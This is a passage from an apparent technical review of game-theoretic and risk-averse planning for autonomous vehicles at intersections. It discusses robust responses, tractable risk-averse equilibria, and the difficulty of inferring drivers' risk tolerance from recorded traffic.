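In their cognitive hierarchy paper, Sarkar and colleagues propose a robust response that guards against the worst type of driver instead of the worst action. The planner begins with five models of how the other driver might behave: the accommodating and non-accommodating automata, a level-1 driver, and two relaxed versions of Nash equilibrium. It combines each model with every possible safety aspiration and discards the combinations that don't fit what the driver has done so far. It then rates each of its own actions in two steps:

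1. For each remaining type, assume that the driver makes whichever of that type's possible moves is best for the AV.
2. Take the lowest of these ratings.

The planner chooses the action with the highest result, so it is pessimistic about the driver's type but optimistic about what a driver of that type will do.

Suppose the AV in the crossing game considers two types of driver possible, a stubborn one who always goes and a flexible one who might go or wait. Going is worth −L against the stubborn driver and 3 against the flexible one, while waiting is worth 1 against either. The AV rates each action by its worst case across the possible types, so going rates −L and the AV waits whether L is 1, 5 or 20. If the other driver then brakes and this rules out the stubborn type, going rates 3 and the AV goes at every L. A maxmin AV would still wait, because the flexible driver might go.

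In this method, the AV's observations determine its choice, and its risk tolerance has no effect. The method is less conservative than maxmin, but it can fail if the AV rules out a type too early or if the flexible driver doesn't make the convenient move.

Sarkar and colleagues tested their models in three scenarios based on common types of crash in a US government database:

- **Intersection clearance.** The light has just turned yellow with a left-turning car in the intersection and two oncoming cars close to it. The left-turning car should get out without a crash, and no car should end up stuck in the middle.
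- **Merge before an intersection.** A left-turning car is in the wrong lane and wants to move in front of another car that is about to turn left. The other car should let it in.
- **Parking pullout.** A parked car wants to join traffic as another car approaches from behind. The parked car should wait.

They varied the approach speeds and used every combination of five safety aspirations. On average, the robust response and the automata-based level-1 model succeeded more often than the equilibrium models or the ordinary level-1 model. In the merge and the parking pullout, the success of the first two also varied little with the drivers' safety aspirations.

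However, the robust response had the highest crash rate of the five models in the merge simulations, at 5.3%, just above the automata-based level-1 model. None of the models crashed in the other two scenarios.

The merge begins with the cars close together, so success and safety conflict. Under most of the models, the best outcome was for the merging car to wait, which counted as a failure. A planner that tries to merge more often will have more successes but also more chances to crash.

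### Risk-averse equilibria that are easier to compute

Adding risk attitudes to a game need not make it harder to solve. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that their robust equilibria are no harder to compute than Nash equilibria, and that existing methods for solving two-player games also work for the robust version. Finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even with two players, but not in a game as small as the crossing game.

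Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, combine risk aversion with quantal response, in which players choose with some noise. They prove that, with enough risk aversion and noise, the players' equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time, so the computing time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the game. The amounts needed do not depend on the payoffs. The result covers games with any number of players, including those in which the players make a fixed number of moves in a changing environment, as drivers do.

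The players in this model are averse to the randomness of their opponents and the environment, but not to their own. Without this restriction, the game may have no equilibrium, even a mixed one.

To check whether this equilibrium resembles human behavior, Mazumdar and colleagues compared it with average play in 13 laboratory games. They found that parameters within the tractable range could reproduce that play to within 1%. Because they fitted the parameters to each game, the result shows that the model is flexible enough to describe people's behavior, but not that it can predict what they will do in a new game.

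A designer who increases a planner's risk aversion until the game is easy to solve also changes how the AV drives. That level of risk aversion could be too high for a busy junction or too low beside a school.

### Caution that varies with the uncertainty

A fixed θ or ε applies the same attitude throughout an encounter, although uncertainty usually falls as the other road user's intention becomes clearer. The robust response does adapt, by discarding types of driver. Lanzetti and colleagues note that their results still hold if each player has its own ε, so a designer could give the AV a high ε for a pedestrian it has just seen and a lower ε for one who has stopped and looked at the vehicle.

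*Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead limits the probability that the AV leaves its safety envelope, the region it should stay inside. The paper cites evidence that people in dense traffic accept a similar risk. In the crossing game, an AV that accepted at most a 10% chance of conflict would go only if the other driver's probability of going was 10% or less. The same rule would apply at an L of 1, 5 or 20, because all three thresholds are above 10%. The limit is easy to explain to a regulator, but it applies equally to a scrape and a fatal crash unless the designer sets a separate limit for each.

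A planner can also vary its caution over time. *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* describes one that treats other drivers as adversaries only during the part of its planning horizon when hostile behaviour is most likely. This keeps room for an escape while letting the AV count on ordinary cooperation at other times. An AV that assumed hostility throughout might never find a safe gap.

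The 2026 planners by Mustafa and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, described earlier, use the other vehicle's movements to resolve uncertainty about who goes first. A small move that shows whether the other driver will yield can make it safe to go sooner. Mustafa and colleagues' planner merged faster and with fewer collisions than one that predicted first and then planned, so greater speed didn't require a higher risk tolerance.

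### When waiting is the riskier choice

In most of these examples, a more robust or risk-averse AV is more likely to slow down or wait, because the worst possible outcome comes from going. This tendency changes if the worst outcome comes from waiting instead.

Suppose an AV has stopped partway through a left turn as the light changes from yellow to red. If it completes the turn now, it gets a guaranteed payoff of 1. If it waits for a more comfortable gap, there is a 95% chance that the cross traffic holds back and it gets 2, and a 5% chance that a driver pulls out into the gap and it gets −10. The expected payoff of waiting is 1.4, so a risk-neutral AV waits.

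A risk-averse AV goes because, with ρ at 0.5, waiting has an entropic value of about −4.1. The same ρ was enough to make the AV wait in the earlier gamble. A robust AV that expects the cross traffic to hold back, but allows for a 10% chance that it doesn't, values waiting at 0.8 and also goes, as does a maxmin AV. To an observer, these AVs would look bolder than the risk-neutral one.

The intersection-clearance simulations by Sarkar and colleagues seem to show the opposite. Under every model, success depended heavily on the drivers' safety aspirations, and successes were concentrated in runs where the left-turning car had a low safety aspiration. Sarkar and colleagues explain that cars with high aspirations would tend to get stuck in the intersection.

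But the safety score in that simulation depended only on the gaps between the cars in the game, the left-turning car and two oncoming ones. There was no cross traffic, so a car left in the intersection was in no danger once the oncoming cars had passed or stopped. A high safety aspiration therefore favoured waiting, even though on a real road the cross street would soon have a green light.

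## Inferring drivers' risk tolerance from recorded traffic

Researchers can estimate how much risk drivers accept by filming an intersection and working backwards from what the drivers did. The recording shows the drivers' moves but not how they reasoned about each other, so the researchers have to assume a solution concept. A different assumption can give a very different estimate.

Suppose a recording of the crossing game shows one driver going while the other, whose conflict loss is 5, waits. Several kinds of reasoning could lead the first driver to go, and each fits a different range for that driver's conflict loss L.

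| How the driver reasons | Values of L that fit |
|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibrium | any |
| Stackelberg leader, follower certain to yield | any |
| Maxmax | any |
| Risk dominance | below 5 |
| Level-1, expecting the other to go half the time | below 2 |
| Maxmin | below 0 |
| Level-1, expecting a maxmax driver | below −1 |

A driver who goes could be a risk-tolerant level-1 reasoner, or a very cautious person who happens to lead or who considers only the best outcome. Watching the same driver many times doesn't necessarily help, because in the mixed equilibrium, how often a driver goes depends on the other driver's conflict loss. A researcher could collect thousands of encounters and learn nothing about the driver's own loss.

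Decision noise is another unknown. Suppose a driver goes in a third of encounters where they expect the other driver to go with a probability of 25%. A quantal response with an L of 20 and a precision of 0.23 fits this frequency, but so does one with an L of 10 and a precision of 1.39. The two fits differ in safer encounters. If the probability that the other driver goes falls to 10%, the driver goes 53% of the time under the first fit and 90% under the second.

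Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, analyse a related ambiguity. Doubling every payoff and halving the precision leaves a player's behaviour unchanged, so observed behaviour alone cannot determine both the payoffs and the precision. They identify conditions under which fixing the scale of the payoffs makes it possible to recover both. The crossing game already fixes this scale by setting the payoff for going first at 3, but a researcher would still need to observe the driver at more than one level of danger.

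### Nash equilibrium with errors

Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models of driving with drone footage of a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. The footage includes 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, and the turning vehicles provided 12,526 games. In each game, drivers first choose a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, and then a trajectory.

The models belong to three families, all of which allow for noise. In the first, every driver is level-0 and uses maxmax or maxmin. In the second, the drivers are a mixture of level-0 and level-1. In the third, called Nash equilibrium with quantal errors, drivers choose manoeuvres according to a pure Nash equilibrium but sometimes make mistakes. The models also differ in which trajectories a driver considers for each manoeuvre. Some use a single typical trajectory, while others add random variations or the extremes of what the vehicle could do.

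In the model with quantal errors, a driver takes for granted that the others will play their equilibrium actions. The probability of an action is proportional to

exp(−λ × shortfall)

where λ is the precision and the shortfall is how much less the action pays than the equilibrium action. If a game has several equilibria, the model uses the one that gives the smallest shortfall. In the crossing game, going has no shortfall in one equilibrium and waiting has none in the other. The model therefore gives each a probability of 50%, whatever the driver's L.

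The Nash models generally did best. Under these models, the payoffs of drivers' actual manoeuvres were closer to those of the predicted manoeuvres. The Nash models also usually predicted manoeuvres better in games that Sarkar and Czarnecki had held back for testing. The two best-fitting models were Nash models that included the extreme trajectories, with Akaike information criterion scores of about −264 and −268 (lower is better).

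The exception was the Nash model with a single trajectory per manoeuvre, which had the worst predictive accuracy of all 25 models. Sarkar and Czarnecki recommend a level-0 or level-1 model for planners that can compute only one trajectory per manoeuvre.

Some of the Nash models' advantage may come from the way they count errors, since a game with more equilibria gives them more chances to match the manoeuvre the driver chose. The test on unseen games offers some protection against this, because a model that gives two manoeuvres a probability of 50% each scores worse than one that favours the driver's actual choice.

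This study reveals little about risk tolerance because it gave every driver the same weights: 0.25 on distance from other vehicles, 0.5 on pedestrians' right of way and 0.25 on progress. A driver who was bolder than these weights imply would appear to be making mistakes. Precision varied more between situations than between models. In the Nash model with the highest overall precision, the mean was 27.7 for drivers preparing to turn left and 385.9 for drivers turning right. The lower precision for drivers preparing to turn left may mean that they make more mistakes, or that they differ more in how much danger they accept.

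For drivers who accelerated or braked hard, a level-0 maxmax model had the highest precision, at 117.6. Some apparently aggressive drivers may therefore be optimists, but the evidence is weak because the best Nash model was nearly as precise, at 114.2.

### The same drivers, careful or reckless

In their cognitive hierarchy paper, Sarkar and colleagues let safety aspiration vary. They used 1,678 games between a turning vehicle and an oncoming one, taken from the Waterloo footage and from inD, a set of recordings at German intersections. Each game lasted six seconds, with a decision every two seconds. A game counted as a match if some combination of the two drivers' aspirations made the observed moves part of the model's solution.

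One of their relaxed versions of Nash equilibrium is the safety-satisficing equilibrium. It starts from a subgame perfect equilibrium but assumes that drivers will accept any action that is safe enough. If the other driver plays the equilibrium action, a driver with a safety aspiration of γ may choose any action for which

safety ≥ min(safety of own equilibrium action, γ)

The table compares this model with three others. The accommodating automaton is the level-0 driver who prefers to wait. The dynamic level-k model describes a level-1 driver who updates beliefs about such automata. The standard level-k model uses a precision of 1. Each cell gives the match rate, with the mean safety aspiration in brackets.

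| Model | Canada, left turns (1,103 games) | Canada, right turns (311) | Germany, left turns (187) | Germany, right turns (77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-satisficing equilibrium | 69% (−0.84) | 90% (−0.94) | 70% (−0.86) | 53% (−0.85) |
| Dynamic level-k | 55% (0.19) | 65% (0.30) | 51% (0.51) | 53% (−0.40) |
| Accommodating automaton | 82% (0.82) | 91% (0.84) | 92% (0.75) | 82% (0.79) |
| Standard level-k | 18% (−0.07) | 43% (0.33) | 38% (0.37) | 44% (−0.10) |

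The Canadian right turns illustrate the identification problem. The automaton matched 91% of these games and the safety-satisficing equilibrium matched 90%, so at least 80% of the games matched both. But on a scale from −1 to 1, the mean aspiration was 0.84 under one model and −0.94 under the other. Largely the same drivers appear either very careful or reckless, depending on how the researcher assumes they reason. Aspiration doesn't play exactly the same role in both models, but the gap is very large.

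A free parameter can raise a model's match rate because it gives the model several chances to match each game. If each of two drivers has five possible aspirations, the model can try 25 combinations. Suppose a useless model had a 10% chance of matching a game with each combination. If the chances were independent, at least one combination would match 93% of the time. In practice the combinations' predictions overlap, so the benefit is smaller, but a high match rate is still weaker evidence than it looks.

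The safety-satisficing equilibrium is especially flexible. No safety score is below −1, so a driver with an aspiration of −1 may choose any action. This probably explains why the estimated aspirations cluster at low values, where the model permits the most actions. By the printed definition, the model should match every game that has a pure equilibrium. Since it did not match every game, either some games had no pure equilibrium or the researchers' code applied a stricter condition.

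The match rate also does not penalize a model for allowing many different moves. The test for the standard level-k model was stricter, since a game counted only if the model gave the observed moves a probability of at least 50%.

Sarkar and colleagues consider the dynamic level-k model more reasonable than the safety-satisficing equilibrium because they assume that the average driver has a moderate aspiration, between −0.5 and 0.5. This assumption is plausible, but they did not estimate the true distribution of aspirations, so their preference between the models depends on a belief about risk tolerance. The dynamic level-k model still failed to match between 35% and 49% of the games.

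A driver's aspiration may also change during an encounter. Sarkar and colleagues found left turns at the Canadian intersection harder to match because impatient drivers crept forward as they waited, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed aspiration. In the German recordings, left-turning drivers began behind the stop line and had less reason to creep.

### What one choice reveals about a threshold

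In their 2023 paper, Sarkar and colleagues instead looked for every safety aspiration that could explain a driver's choice. They used 1,667 games at an intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a crosswalk. For a driver who responds to what the other driver actually does, as in a Nash equilibrium, the method has three steps:

1. Find the safety score of each action the driver could have taken, given the other driver's action.
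2. Divide the scale from −1 to 1 into intervals at these scores.
3. Test one aspiration from each interval, and keep the whole interval if the observed action comes out best.

One test per interval is enough because the threshold rule ranks the actions in the same way throughout the interval.

In the paper's right-turn example, suppose the driver waits while the oncoming car speeds up. Turning has a safety score of −0.9 and waiting has 0.5. A driver whose aspiration is below −0.9 would consider both actions safe enough and turn, because turning makes more progress. A driver with any higher aspiration would wait, so the driver's aspiration could be anywhere from −0.9 to 1. If the driver had turned, it would have to be below −0.9, so a bold action in a dangerous situation narrows the estimate much more than a cautious one.

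Maxmax and maxmin drivers don't respond to a particular action by the other driver, so for them the method uses the safety scores for every action that driver could have taken. The table shows the percentage of games in which at least one aspiration could explain the driver's choice.

| Assumed reasoning | Intersection | Roundabout | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 68% | 96.9% | 100% |
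| Maxmax | 72.2% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| Maxmin | 72.3% | 56.9% | 64.3% |

Nash equilibrium explains far more choices at the roundabout and crosswalk, but slightly fewer at the intersection. The best explanation of how drivers reason may therefore depend on the type of conflict point.

When Sarkar and colleagues used a weighted sum of safety and progress instead of a threshold, they could explain every choice in all three places under all three kinds of reasoning. This result is weak because, with two manoeuvres and a known action by the other driver, some weight can explain any choice unless the rejected manoeuvre was both safer and faster. It also gives no reason to prefer one kind of reasoning over another.

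The average estimated aspirations were mostly near zero, while the weights clustered at high and low values. Sarkar and colleagues interpret the clusters as a sign that drivers usually emphasise either safety or progress, not a mixture. Aspirations also appeared steadier than weights, differing significantly between speed groups in 42% of comparisons, compared with 72% for the weights.

Much of this pattern may come from how they picked a single value from each range. For an aspiration, they plotted the centre of the interval, so the waiting driver in the example gets 0.05, although anything from −0.9 to 1 would fit. For a weight in a strategic model, they chose the value that gave the driver's action the highest score. Any weight on safety above about 0.39 explains the same driver's choice, but this rule gives 1, and it would give 0 for a driver who turned. The estimates would cluster like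 this even if every driver had a moderate weight.

Where speed made a significant difference, faster drivers had lower aspirations and lower weights on safety. Bold people may drive faster, but an ordinary driver who arrives too fast may also proceed because a fast car has fewer safe ways to stop.

Sarkar and colleagues also tested whether estimated preferences improve predictions. They trained a regression tree on 80% of the games to predict a driver's weight or aspiration from the speed, the task, the type of location and the assumed reasoning. They then solved the remaining games with Nash equilibrium, Stackelberg equilibrium, maxmax, maxmin and level-k reasoning. In the Stackelberg games, the driver without the right of way was the follower.

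Predictions using learned preferences were more accurate than those using equal fixed weights under every solution concept. Weighted sums did better at the intersection and roundabout, and thresholds did better at the crosswalk. A model in which drivers followed the rule of waiting for others performed worse. Estimating preferences can therefore improve predictions even when the designer doesn't know which solution concept is right. But the tree learned separate preferences for each solution concept, so these may reflect corrections for errors in the assumed reasoning as well as what drivers want.

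### Serious conflicts are rare

Encounters in which both drivers go are the most informative, but ordinary recordings contain few of them. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Nash model to the trajectories of 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C. Each vehicle had ten parameters of its own, including a weight, similar to L, on avoiding predicted conflicts.

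The researchers could not determine this weight from the recordings. They varied it from 10 to 1,000 for 55 vehicles that had a conflicting partner. The median effect on the position error was 0.00 metres when the model was given where each vehicle would end up, and 0.06 metres when it was not. The conflict term was rarely active because the vehicles seldom came close to a collision.

The weight did matter in simulations of tighter conflicts, 43% of which originally ended in a collision. Khakpour and colleagues eliminated these collisions by setting the weight according to safety targets and strengthening the penalty for contact. A researcher could instead look for near misses in the recordings, but the drivers involved may be unusually bold or inattentive.

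The recordings were slightly more informative about how the vehicles' decisions depend on each other. In cross-validation, the Nash model's position error was 0.33 metres lower than a version in which each driver planned around a fixed forecast, and 0.32 metres lower than a fully cooperative version. These differences were statistically significant but small. On 96 vehicles held back for testing, the Nash model's average error was 7.42 metres.

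*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) estimates payoffs in games like the crossing game under two assumptions about how players settle on their actions. It tests each approach on synthetic games and on simulated traffic at uncontrolled intersections. Applying its formulas to the crossing game shows which outcomes would be informative.

Under the first assumption, the players follow a correlated equilibrium, like drivers at a traffic light. A driver whom the signal tells to go must not prefer to wait, which requires

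3 × P(driver goes alone) ≥ (1 + L) × P(both go)

If the driver goes alone ten times for every conflict, L can be at most 29. Similarly, if the driver yields ten times for every deadlock, L must be at least −0.7. The L values of the tolerant, middling and cautious AVs all fall within this range. If the recording contains no conflicts or deadlocks, every L above −1 fits equally well.

Under the second assumption, each player repeatedly makes a noisy best response to the other's last move. The formula implies that, in the long run, the two players' simultaneous choices are statistically independent. For example, if both drivers have an L of 5 and a precision of 1, both go in about 24% of rounds. If recorded drivers took turns going first but almost never both went or both waited, their choices would not be independent, and we could reject this assumption without knowing anyone's risk tolerance.

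### Learning risk and reasoning together

Tian and colleagues jointly estimated rewards, a risk parameter and reasoning levels. The risk parameter determines how strongly an agent distorts probabilities, as in prospect theory. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the rewards and the risk parameter and computes how agents at level 1 and level 2 would behave. After every move, it updates the probabilities it assigns to each agent's possible levels. It then adjusts the rewards and the risk parameter to make the observed moves more likely.

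They tested the algorithm on 100 pairs of trajectories from the grid with two doors described earlier. It identified the two agents' levels correctly in 86% and 92% of cases. The correlation between the learned and true rewards averaged 0.88, compared with 0.54 for a risk-neutral method that treated each agent as a follower who knew the other's path.

This shows that the algorithm can separate the quantities when its model of reasoning is correct. The simulated agents followed the model that the algorithm assumed, including its level-0 behaviour. Human drivers might use a different level-0 rule or not reason in levels at all, and the algorithm could then wrongly attribute the difference to a distorted view of probability. Tian and colleagues left tests on recorded driving for future work.

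Data from many different situations makes risk tolerance easier to infer, because the same parameters have to explain behaviour in all of them. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) notes that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour in a single environment leaves several utility functions possible.

### Estimating a driver's type during the encounter

An AV can observe another driver for only a few seconds, so most planners assume a solution concept and estimate only that driver's type or role. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, cite planners that update their estimates of aggressiveness, strategy, or who is leading, but point out that each planner still works within a specified form of game. If that form is wrong, the error may bias the estimate of aggressiveness.

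*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian game in which each road user has several possible types, such as aggressive or conservative. Each type has its own objective function, and the planner uses past movement to estimate each type's probability. It then computes a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each type's plan is the best on average, given the plans of the other road users' possible types.

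Suppose the other driver in the crossing game has a 30% chance of being an aggressive type, for whom going is dominant, and a 70% chance of being an ordinary type with an L of 5. There is always an equilibrium in which the AV waits and both types go. An equilibrium in which the AV goes and only the ordinary type waits exists for the tolerant and middling AVs, but not for the cautious one, because 30% is above its threshold of 12.5%. The AV's risk tolerance therefore affects which equilibria exist, although it made no difference when the other driver was certain to be ordinary.

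Huang and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities because everyone can see the same past movements. But a human driver may have little idea how an AV interprets a slight hesitation.

The planner by Distelzweig and colleagues avoids types altogether. For each nearby vehicle, it compares the latest movement with two forecasts, one from the game and one from the original motion predictor. If the game's forecast is closer, the planner's confidence in the game rises. It gives each possible trajectory a weight, and in each round of best responses multiplies that weight by

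exp(confidence × reward)

Suppose yielding would give another vehicle a reward 2 higher than continuing. At a confidence of 1, one round multiplies the odds of yielding over continuing by 7.4. At a confidence of 0.2, it multiplies them by only 1.5, so the planner stays close to the original forecast and drives more conservatively. A bold driver, a distracted one and one who reasons differently could all reduce the confidence in the same way. The planner can respond sensibly without distinguishing between them, but the confidence gives no information about how the driver would behave in a more dangerous encounter.

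Simulations can exaggerate how well a planner estimates driving style. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests whether a planner can identify the different driving styles of five simulated vehicles as an AV merges among them. The true styles are known, but they are settings in a car-following model rather than people's attitudes to danger.

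### Separating risk tolerance from reasoning

A driving simulator experiment could remove the need to forecast by telling participants that an automated car will go in 10%, 25% or 50% of encounters. They would then have no reason to work out what the car expects of them, and the probability at which they switch from going to waiting would indicate their L. In the crossing game, someone who switches at 25% has an L of 8. A participant's L in the simulator would not carry over to real roads, where a crash has real consequences, but how it compares with other participants' might.

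The experimenters could then let participants play against each other and vary what each side loses in a conflict. Different kinds of reasoning predict different changes:

| How the driver reasons | Driver's own loss rises | Other driver's loss rises |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmax | No change | No change |
| Level-1, expecting the other to go half the time | Goes less | No change |
| Level-2, expecting such a level-1 driver | No change | Goes more |
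| Risk dominance | Goes less | Goes more |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | No change | Goes less |

For the level-1 and level-2 drivers, a change appears only when the loss crosses 2, so the experiment would need a wide range of losses. Altruism could also confuse the results, since it too makes drivers respond to the other person's loss. Paying participants based on their own outcomes wouldn't fully solve this, but a separate task could measure how much they care about other people's payoffs.

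An AV could also run a limited version of this experiment by varying its own approach. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) studies how a leader can learn a follower's payoffs by trying different strategies. It finds that a follower's mistakes help the leader do this, because two actions the follower chooses almost equally often must have similar payoffs. A perfectly rational follower would never choose the worse action, so the leader could not tell how much worse it was.

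The timing of speed changes in ordinary traffic recordings could provide evidence about how drivers reason. Li and colleagues examined 11,879 interactions in six datasets and compared when each vehicle's speed first departed from what the road alone would explain. They classified changes within 0.4 seconds of each other as concurrent. Among 436 interactions with crossing or converging paths in one dataset, the changes were concurrent in 44% and sequential in 49%, and only one vehicle changed its speed in the other 7%. When the changes were sequential, a stable order was more common than alternating changes.

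A simultaneous game fits better when both vehicles change speed at the same time, and a leader-follower game fits when they change speed in a stable order. But the vehicle that changes speed first isn't necessarily the leader, because a driver may brake early to yield. Li and colleagues found that an early change by one vehicle did not always produce a measurable response from the other.

Researchers could also ask people how dangerous an encounter feels. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) uses ratings of short clips to estimate how perceived risk changes from moment to moment. In a separate simulator study with 25 participants, the estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with continuous ratings. If drivers rated their own encounters this way, researchers could distinguish those who go despite seeing serious danger from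 those who go because they expect the other driver to wait.
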